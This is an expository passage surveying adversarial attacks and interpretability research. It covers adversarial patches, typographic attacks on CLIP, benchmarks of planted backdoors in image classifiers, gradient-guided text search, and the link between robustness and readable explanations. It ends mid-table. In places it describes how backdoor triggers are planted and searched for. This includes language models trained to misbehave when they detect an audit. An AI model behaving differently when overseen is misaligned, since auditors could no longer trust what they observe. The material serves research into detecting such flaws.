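A patch optimised pixel by pixel can fool a network reliably and still be hard to describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tried to make attacks that a person could describe. They adjusted the latent variables of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs, rather than individual pixels. These variables are the internal activations from which BigGAN builds up an image. The aim was to produce a patch that would push ResNet-50,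 a standard image classifier, towards a chosen class when pasted into many photographs at random positions.

A patch that makes a classifier label other images "fly" is uninformative if it simply shows a fly. Casper and colleagues therefore added "disguise" terms to the penalty, alongside total variation. These terms favour patches that look real to the discriminator (the network trained with BigGAN to tell generated images from genuine ones) and that a classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the target.

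Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the attack, each with 250 successfully disguised patches. The version that worked directly on pixels, without the generator or the disguise terms, was the least effective at fooling the network, even though it could in principle produce any patch the generator could. The generator evidently helped the search find effective patches, as well as helping people make sense of them. When a shrunken photograph of the target class was pasted in instead, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so the successful patches were doing something that an ordinary picture of the target doesn't. Casper and colleagues also printed their ten best patches, chosen from 100, and photographed each beside nine objects. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, with a standard deviation just as large, so some combinations of patch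 and object worked well and others hardly at all.

These results don't show that the network responds to what a person sees in the patch. The patches that made it classify bees as flies contained coloured balls, but they might have worked because of a faint pattern that nobody noticed. To test this, Casper and colleagues used copy/paste attacks, which replace the generated patch with an ordinary photograph of an object. They pasted a traffic light, which has coloured circles, into a photograph that the network had classified as a bee with 55% confidence. The network then classified the image as a fly with 97% confidence. The traffic light photograph didn't contain any faint pattern that the optimiser might have added to the patch, so the result supports the suspected association between coloured balls and flies.

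Carter and colleagues had designed copy/paste attacks from feature visualisations in 2019. The adversarial version also takes the source image into account. A visualisation of "fly" shows what raises the "fly" score in general, whereas these patches are optimised on photographs of one class, such as bees, and show what would make the model classify a bee as a fly. Patches that made it classify traffic lights as flies looked different. Casper and colleagues found no sign that feature visualisation suggested anything useful to paste for two similar classes, Indian and African elephants.

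As evidence about how often such interpretations are right, the experiment is thin. A person chose the object after studying the patches, could try up to ten photographs of it for most of the attacks, and the published examples are the six images out of 50 on which each attack worked best. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, removed the human choice. Their method, SNAFUE, runs as follows:

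1. Generate ten adversarial patches for a source and a target class.
2. Pass the patches and more than 200,000 natural images through the target network, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Take the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target among its ten likeliest classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

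SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of, usually with objects like those people had picked. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. About 7% of the 50,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source images, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class. This is a demanding comparison because the cut patches show the target itself. Some of the successful patches are easy to explain, such as the cats that made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, presumably because cats sit in boxes in the training photographs.

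Natural patches mostly failed when the two classes were unrelated. In 100 attacks meant to make the network mistake items of clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines, the generated patches usually fooled it on more than half of the images, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. Either SNAFUE picked the wrong objects, or the generated patches relied on something that no natural object in the collection has. If the second explanation is right, describing those patches by the objects they resemble would not explain why they fool the network.

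### From neurons to a weakness

Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to design an attack. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned to match images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons respond to the same concept in different forms. One fires both for pictures of Spider-Man and for the word "spider".

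OpenAI describes another, the "finance" neuron, which responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. They called attacks that use written words "typographic attacks" and found that handwritten words often worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it as an iPod. A conventional adversarial patch also works on physical objects, but the attacker has to compute it first.

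The attack works because either a picture or a word can activate the finance neuron, and later layers receive an activation that doesn't by itself show which one caused it. Someone who knew only that CLIP had been trained on images and text might have thought of writing on an apple without looking at any neurons. But in this case the neurons were inspected first, which gave a reason to expect the attack to work and a guess about which words would work on which classes.

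The research used the second-smallest of CLIP's ResNet-based versions. According to OpenAI, the weakness is peculiar to CLIP and comes from training on images and text together. This explanation predicts that a classifier trained only on labelled photographs would not have the weakness to the same degree.

### Finding planted backdoors

Individual successes like these don't show how often interpretability tools help people find flaws they don't already know about. Real flaws make a poor test because nobody has a full list of them, so the 2023 paper that introduced SNAFUE proposed a benchmark of planted flaws. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on altered training data to give it twelve backdoors, or trojans. Each one makes the network choose a wrong class whenever a certain trigger appears.

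| Type of trigger | Example | Training images altered per trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted anywhere makes the label "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | An image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the photograph makes the label "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500, relabelled only | 31–43% |

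Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image, and the other half only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools, eight that synthesise inputs and one, SNAFUE, that assembles them from natural images. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which differed in how they represented the image and in whether they maximised the target class's score or the activation of inner neurons that feed into it. One, TABOR, came from research on detecting backdoors. The others were pixel-level adversarial patches, the generator-based patches of 2021, a variant that retrains the generator to produce a range of patches, and SNAFUE. Each tool made 100 images for each backdoor, and the ten with the best loss went into a survey.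 Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine.

No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The best were SNAFUE, the two generator-based attacks, and one version of feature visualisation that maximised the target class's score. TABOR and the versions of feature visualisation that represented images as waves did worst. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the target class, perhaps because many neurons together recognise a trigger and most of what any one neuron responds to is unrelated to it. Showing people the results from all the tools at once gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of these approaches worked for style triggers.

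Attribution methods did badly even though they had an easier task. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on images that already contained a patch trigger, and measured how closely each saliency map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector that uses no information about the network.

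Three of the four best tools came from research on attacks, or built on it, which is good evidence that this borrowing helps. The result doesn't clearly favour attacks over interpretability, because a feature visualisation was among the best four and pixel-level patches were not. A good constraint on the image may matter more than which field a tool came from. Another caveat is that Stephen Casper led the work on both the benchmark and the generator-based attacks. The test is also easier than real debugging, because participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list and networks learn planted associations unusually strongly.

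*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held the following year, in which the score to beat was 49%. An entry called RFLA-Gen2, a refined version of the generator-based attack, set a new record. Entrants could also use any method to identify four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret, all of them natural objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant).

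| Entry | What it shows people | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Adversarial patches from a retrained generator | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Synthesised triggers with captions, refined by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype generation | Lightly constrained feature visualisations | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural images | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activations, without optimising an input, and uses the gradient to measure how sensitive a class is to that direction. It then looks for concepts that the class is sensitive to in the backdoored network but not in a clean network trained on the same classes. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the two networks, so both perfect scores came from methods that had a clean network for comparison, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

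Across the two rounds, people identified every patch and natural-object trigger with at least one tool, but they could not identify the style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that either the tools cannot depict a style well or style triggers are too hard for survey participants to interpret in any form.

### Searching for text

Language models take text as discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a search cannot follow a gradient in small steps as it can with pixels. Early attempts at activation maximisation for text optimised the numerical vectors that represent tokens, but replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens could lose most of the activation.

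Attack researchers found a way round this. A method published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient only as a rough guide to which replacements for a token look promising. It tries a sample of them on the model and keeps the best, then repeats the process. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, turned this search inward. In their account, an attack and a feature visualisation for text differ mainly in where the target lies, which is the model's output for an attack and its internals for a visualisation. For a text t of n tokens and an internal activation f, they maximise

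f(t) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

H measures how improbable each token is under the language model m, given the tokens before it. The second term therefore favours fluent text, just as a total variation penalty favours smooth images. The right weight on fluency isn't known in advance, so the method, called evolutionary prompt optimisation, keeps a population of texts and scores each with a different λ. With a population of one and λ = 0, it is the same as the attack's search but with a new target.

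In Pythia-12B, an open language model, one neuron responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Optimising inputs showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to several such phrases run together, which are too rare to turn up in a practical search of real text. But peak activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 optimisation runs from different starting points, so a single run can miss what the neuron mainly responds to.

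How much optimising text improves on searching real text depends on how natural the result has to be. For random directions in Pythia's activations, optimised texts produced the strongest responses when fluency didn't matter. When Thompson and colleagues kept only texts about as predictable as ordinary writing, the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text produced slightly stronger responses than the optimised ones.

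In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to 205 features found by sparse autoencoders in two small open models, counting only texts whose predictability was in the range typical of human writing. In about 95% of cases, optimised text activated the feature more strongly than the strongest known dataset example. The optimised texts also showed that some feature labels were inaccurate. One feature's dataset examples suggested it was about present-day celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another had a misleading automatic description and mostly fired on the number "1".

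*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that the borrowed search relies on a noisy gradient estimate. Replacements that the gradient ranked highly were not much more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, though the largest improvements tended to come from the highest-ranked ones. The paper's method starts with texts that the model considers likely, keeps separate groups of candidates so that they don't all converge on one answer, and mixes gradient-guided replacements with ones the model proposes. It reached a higher activation than the original attack search on 70.4% of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, another small open model.

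The two studies rank the older methods in opposite orders. In ContextBench, evolutionary prompt optimisation beats the plain attack search on 92% of features, while in the ADAPT comparison the plain search wins on 63%. This is probably mainly because ContextBench discards text that isn't fluent, while ADAPT compares raw activations. Which comparison is more relevant depends on the purpose. Graham and colleagues want inputs that could plausibly occur once a model is in use, which rules out gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues want to know what a feature represents. When three raters, one of them an author, scored texts for 60 features, a fluency penalty didn't make the texts easier to interpret. Attackers have a reason to produce fluent text that interpretability researchers don't, because some defences filter out improbable text.

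Backdoors have proved much harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly when a secret phrase appeared, then searched for text that made the wrong answers more likely. Evolutionary prompt optimisation recovered a one-token phrase in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the plain attack search, and neither method recovered a phrase of two or three tokens. When a search changes one token at a time, the wrong answers don't become more likely until the whole phrase is in place.

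In another of Graham and colleagues' models, the trigger was any sign that the model was being audited. The search never produced a recognisable trigger when it targeted the model's answers, but nearly every result set off the behaviour when it targeted an internal direction that separates texts with the trigger from texts without it. Finding that direction required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. Still, the contrast suggests that the main obstacle is the choice of target, not the search.

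### What can excite a unit and what normally does

An optimised input shows what can excite a neuron strongly, but not necessarily what excites it on ordinary inputs. Much of the criticism of feature visualisation concerns this gap. *Feature Visualization* warns that an optimised image may show only one facet of what a neuron represents, whereas a search through a dataset turns up varied examples. Above an activation of 5, the "example" neuron in Pythia responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5. The optimised texts therefore describe the neuron accurately at its peak but not over most of its range. Judy Borowski and colleagues reported in 2020 that natural images explain the activations of image classifiers better than the feature visualisations of the time.

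This objection applies when an interpreter uses an optimised input to say what a unit is for. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who needs only one input that works, or to someone looking for flaws. A backdoor trigger, for example, is designed to activate the model but is normally absent from its inputs, and a dataset without the trigger will never reveal it.

Even then, dataset examples are an unreliable standard. If two properties usually occur together in the data, such as a topic and a language, the examples can't show which one the unit responds to, but an optimised input can contain one without the other. Cardoso and colleagues also point to evidence that methods based on correlations can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

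Their human ratings are the most direct evidence here on the objection. To get the top rating, an optimised text had to show an obvious pattern that matched the feature's strongest dataset examples. For the plain attack search, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and the overwhelming majority of texts that activated a feature more than any dataset example did were interpretable. For these features, pushing the activation beyond its natural range mostly exaggerated the usual pattern rather than revealing a new one. However, the raters had already read an explanation of each feature, which makes a pattern easier to see, and they compared the texts with the strongest natural examples, not typical ones. The result may not carry over to single neurons, because sparse autoencoder features are meant to represent one property each.

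A developer can also alter a network so that its visualisations hide what it does, so agreement with natural examples does not rule out deliberate deception. For a network that has not been altered this way, copy/paste attacks provide a sensible check. If an optimised input suggests that a unit or class responds to coloured circles, an interpreter can show the model ordinary objects with coloured circles and see whether that unit or class responds.

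## Whether robust models are easier to interpret and interpretable models harder to attack

Adversarially trained networks produce readable feature visualisations with less regularisation, and their saliency maps tend to look clearer. The reverse claim, that making a model more interpretable makes it harder to attack, requires separate evidence.

### Clearer gradients after adversarial training

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features a person would notice, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping the values for display.

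They then ran PGD with limits mostly much larger than in training, up to 50 times larger on the simplified ImageNet. With a robust network, the result often looked like a picture of another class, whereas with a standard network it looked like a noisy copy of the original.

Tsipras and colleagues explain this by the invariance that adversarial training encourages. The training penalises a network for reacting to small pixel changes that people ignore, so whatever the network still reacts to should be closer to what people see. They called their experiments "only exploratory".

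Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar improvement inside the network. A robust network's activations are approximately invertible, meaning that searching for an input whose activations match those of a given image produces something like that image. When Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran such a search on a standard network, the result tended to look more like the unrelated image they started from.

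The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations, and that a proper test would need human subjects. It also notes that models made robust by methods other than adversarial training show the same improvement.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) uses a measurement instead of pictures, comparing a model's gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, under three different robustness objectives, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The paper's explanation is that gradients look meaningful when a model ignores changes that lead away from realistic images but still responds to differences between realistic ones. An excessively robust model also loses some sensitivity to differences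 between realistic images, and with it some accuracy.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to derive the effect. They measure robustness at an input x by its straight-line distance to the decision boundary. For a linear model with score f(x) = w·x, that distance is |w·x|/‖w‖. They then define the alignment between an image and its saliency map as

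α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

The gradient of a linear model is w, so alignment and robustness are equal. In the three-variable example from earlier sections, both are 3/3.20 ≈ 0.94, which is also how far DeepFool moved the input.

The identity is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems. Doubling every input value in the example doubles both the distance and the alignment, but the saliency map is still (3, −1, 0.5), so the model is no easier to understand. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In an image of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to x · ∇f(x) even if the map correctly marks the absence of a stroke there.

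In a network built from ReLUs, the score splits into x · ∇f(x) and a remainder β that comes from the network's bias terms. If f is the gap between the top class and its nearest rival, and ρ is the distance to the boundary as estimated from the gradient, then

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |β| / ‖∇f(x)‖

When the last term is small, a robust model must have well-aligned gradients. The converse doesn't hold, because β can cancel x · ∇f(x) and leave a well-aligned input right beside the boundary. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that robust models are easier to interpret.

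Etmann and colleagues tested how alignment relates to robustness in networks of varying robustness, using 1,000 adversarial examples for each. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet model, they found no correlation between alignment and robustness across images, so a clear saliency map doesn't indicate that the image is hard to attack.

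### Training for interpretability

To vary robustness, Etmann and colleagues did not train on attacked images. They added a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed regularising input gradients in 2018 to improve both robustness and interpretability. According to Tsipras and colleagues, this made the gradients easier to read and made targeted adversarial examples for digits and characters resemble the target class. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, credits the method with better resistance to transferred adversarial examples, which is a fairly weak test because the attacker computes them on another network. Etmann and colleagues ran a stronger test by applying PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack directly to their penalised networks,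 though they didn't design an attack with the penalty in mind.

Whether penalising the input gradient counts as training for interpretability is debatable. For a small L2 limit ε, the worst loss an attacker can cause is roughly L + ε‖∇ₓL‖. Penalising the gradient is therefore close to adversarial training with the attack replaced by a formula, so we would expect it to improve robustness.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the connection more directly in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training models with an objective that promotes gradients aligned with human perception. The resulting models were significantly more robust, and robustness increased with alignment. Adding the objective to existing adversarial training methods improved those methods as well. In their summary of the results, they refer to adversarial attacks in general and do not mention adaptive ones.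 Elimadi also cites work by Boopathy and colleagues (2020) and Noack and colleagues (2021) as evidence that training for robust interpretations can support robust classification.

Etmann and colleagues had anticipated a difficulty with experiments of this kind. They suggested a penalty of their own:

λ · ( ‖x‖² · ‖∇f(x)‖² − (x · ∇f(x))² )

It is zero when the image and its saliency map point the same way. But it also shrinks whenever the gradient shrinks, so smaller gradients, rather than alignment, could explain why a network became more robust. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to change the gradient's direction while holding its length fixed.

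*Explainability-Guided Defense*, the 2026 method that uses LIME to find pixels a model shouldn't rely on, has the same problem in a more obvious form. It flags a pixel if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is too sensitive to it, or if its score varies too much when the input changes slightly. It then combines a gradient penalty on those pixels with adversarial training by the fast gradient sign method. With ε at 0.01, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.06% to 71.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100.

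The paper compares the refined model with an unrefined baseline, so the gain could come entirely from the adversarial training. It reports no adaptive attack. Its results also suggest that single-step attacks make the defence look stronger than it is. On images with added noise, blur or weather effects, with ε at 0.03, the refined model averaged 82.45% under the single-step attack but 60.44% under PGD. For images with added fog, the figures were 57.48% and 2.01%.

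The paper's theoretical guarantee is not reassuring either. It assumes that the gradient at each flagged pixel is small and then leaves those pixels out of the calculation. This is unsafe because many small effects add up when an attacker can change every pixel at once, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with their linear argument.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues offer a deeper reason why robustness and interpretability might go together. In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label:

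E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over equally predictive non-robust ones.

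Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each input has 901 variables. The first equals the label y 95% of the time. Each of the other 900 is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1, so by itself it predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But the average of these 900 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy should use it.

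An attacker who can move each variable by 0.2 shifts that average from 0.1y to −0.1y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't reverse the sign of the first variable, which is always 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this problem any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. The averaging classifier's saliency map is spread evenly over 900 variables, while the map for the classifier that uses the first variable highlights only that variable.

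### The relabelled data

To show that real image collections contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Repeat for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.
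5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new network did well on the ordinary test images. Nothing a person could see in the training images would have taught it to recognize cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random, so the perturbations may have added faint traces of visible, robust features. In another, they replaced each class with a fixed alternative, so a network that relied on the visible content of the images would have learned the wrong classes and done poorly on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and again found that the networks learned something that carried over to ordinary images.

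A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until a robust network's activations matched those for each training image, hoping to keep only robust features. A network trained normally on these images had some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the network was only 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. Filtering the data this way is therefore no substitute for adversarial training.

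### Bugs and features

Preetum Nakkiran produced a counterexample in 2019. He optimised perturbations to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on images perturbed in this way and relabelled learned nothing useful about ordinary images. These adversarial examples are "bugs", quirks of one set of weights, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover them.

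Stephen Casper reviewed seven lines of evidence in 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features rather than bugs. He gave most weight to the relabelled data. He judged three other lines inconclusive, including the link between robustness and interpretability, because each side can explain it. Nakkiran's result persuaded him that bugs exist, but he noted that Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to produce them, which suggested that ordinary attacks seldom do.

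Crawford and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on that last step. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average output. If the change is as large as the usual difference between real images of the two classes, the attack has altered a pattern that all the copies learned. If the average barely changes, the example is a bug.

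With small perturbations, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on standard networks were bugs, even without a special term in the objective. Once perturbations exceeded a certain size, most attacks used non-robust features. The two kinds also behave differently under the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label, while about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer reverted to the original label. Crawford and colleagues think that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, which seems more plausible than saying that adversarial examples are all bugs or all features.

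### What a readable explanation leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a standard model relies on patterns that make no sense to people, no explanation of it can be both faithful and readable. Many explanation methods add constraints that make the result look sensible, but for such a model those constraints hide part of what it uses. To get a readable explanation that leaves nothing out, one would have to train a different model.

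The first premise is that standard models use non-robust features on ordinary images as well as under attack. The relabelled data supports this fairly well, because the perturbations came from a standard network's gradients and contained information useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't measure how much of a typical prediction depends on such features, so it doesn't establish how much a readable explanation misses.

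I find the second premise, that people can't understand these features, much weaker.

A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it, whether or not people can understand it. In the toy problem, the average of 900 variables is non-robust but can be described completely in one short sentence. A pattern too faint to see in a single image may also be easy to describe once someone has measured it over thousands of images.

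An explanation that shows people only what they can already see in a picture, such as a tidy saliency map, probably omits part of what a standard image classifier uses. Casper similarly concluded that a full explanation may be possible, but probably not through features that people grasp intuitively.

### Regularisation as the common cause

A rival account is that regularisation, meaning any pressure in training towards simpler or smoother models, might improve robustness and readability separately, with no special role for human perception. The gradient penalty fits this account well, since it produces both effects without using attacks or information about human perception. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, lists insufficient regularisation among the competing theories of adversarial vulnerability, but notes that the theories are not mutually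 exclusive.

In the toy problem, regularising the model and discarding non-robust features are the same operation. With a linear score w·x and a loss that simply rewards agreement with the label, an attacker who can move each variable by ε lowers that agreement by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is a penalty on the gradient. Per unit of weight, the first variable contributes 0.9 on average and each of the others 0.1. When ε is 0.2, these contributions fall to 0.7 and −0.1, so training drops all but the first variable.

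In real networks, more smoothing does not always make gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* found that readability peaks and then declines, which suggests that smoothing alone is not the cause. Different regularisers also remove different weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, protects specifically against bugs. Adversarial training protects against bugs and also encourages a network to learn more robust features. Regularisation is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the term covers too many different methods to be all of it.

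### Outside images

Tsipras and colleagues' invariance argument assumes that people ignore the perturbations. This holds for tiny pixel changes, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers often learn more interpretable features, but that other kinds of data don't show the same match between robust features and patterns people can perceive. In those settings, adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and the explanations less faithful.

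Elimadi's September 2026 experiment tests the link in a language model, using circuits instead of gradients. Bereska had proposed this kind of comparison two years earlier. Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens of web text. One copy had ordinary training. The other six also trained against a ten-step PGD attack on the numerical vectors that represent tokens, with different strengths and weightings. Such an attack can reach vectors that correspond to no actual text.

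The models had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. All seven did so at least 99.4% of the time, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in their circuits. Elimadi also required the loss under the ten-step attack to be close to the loss under a one-step attack, to exclude models that resist only weak attacks. Four robust models passed, and in the most robust of them, the attack raised the loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 in the standard model.

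Elimadi then trained matching sparse autoencoders on both models' activations. The robust model's activations were slightly easier to reconstruct, with 2.65% lower error. On the name task, 1,196 internal features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard model. It took 276 features to account for 90% of the total attribution in the robust model and 343 in the standard one. These are 23.1% and 21.3% of the active features, so the robust model used fewer features, but its attribution was not concentrated in a smaller fraction of them.

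To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and gave the rest the values they would have if the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains. The table gives the smallest circuit, from a fixed set of sizes, that reached each level of faithfulness. It includes a second pair of models trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

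| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi concludes that simpler representations don't guarantee smaller circuits, because the robust model's advantage appears only at high faithfulness. The evidence that they don't is thin. The robust model needed more connections at 70% faithfulness, but the order reverses in the FineWeb pair, and Elimadi doesn't regard a subgraph below 85% as a faithful circuit. The ties are also hard to interpret, because a result of 1,000 means only that the true size is above 512, so a tie could hide a difference as large as the 26% gap in active features.

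The advantage at high faithfulness is more consistent, since all four qualifying robust models show it, but its size depends on the counting rule. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 connections but falls to 92% with 4,000, because adding connections can make a circuit worse. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, so the difference would be twofold instead of eightfold. At 90%, the difference remains fourfold under this stricter rule, but it reflects a modest gap in faithfulness, with the robust model reaching 91% and the standard model 87% at 1,000 connections.

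This result comes from one small model, so it shows that adversarial training can shrink a high-faithfulness circuit without making the model worse at the task, but not how common that is. Elimadi searched for each circuit once, on 200 prompts, and did not measure how much the results vary between training runs. On a second task, choosing a later year than one in the prompt, the robust model's circuit at 95% faithfulness was also smaller, with 2,000 connections against the standard model's 8,000. But the robust model was worse at that task, so its circuit may be smaller because it does less. Even the smaller circuit for names has 2,000 connections, far too many for a person to read through, and Elimadi did not test whether anyone found the robust model easier to understand.

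## Superposition as an explanation of adversarial vulnerability

Superposition could explain why the same networks are hard to interpret and easy to attack. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Researchers then find neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and an attacker can disturb one feature by slightly changing many others. Researchers have good evidence for this explanation in toy networks but much less in real ones.

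### Interference

Suppose a layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Projecting h onto the direction of feature j gives the readout

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over every feature except j. The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is interference. If all the directions are at right angles, every product vⱼ · vᵢ is zero and the readout is exact. But a layer with d dimensions has room for only d such directions, so a layer with more features than that must have some interference.

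Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so most of the aᵢ are zero and the interference stays small. A network can also learn negative biases that cut off small false activations. An attacker gets around both protections by activating many features slightly, with signs chosen so that the interference terms add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that in standard models, at least the output directions have to overlap because there are more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

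### Five classes in a plane

In a simple example, a linear model has five input variables, each holding the evidence for one class. The right answer is the class with the most evidence. The model compresses the variables into two dimensions, where the class directions w₁ to w₅ point to the corners of a regular pentagon. It scores each class by projecting the compressed input onto that class's direction.

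Training can produce this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five sparse features in two dimensions and found that the features formed pentagons. When one feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and placed the other four in two opposite pairs.

To change the label from class 1 to class 2, an attacker must raise the second score relative to the first. Raising input variable i by one unit changes the second score minus the first by wᵢ · (w₂ − w₁). For a given L2 size, the best attack changes each variable in proportion to that number.

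| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
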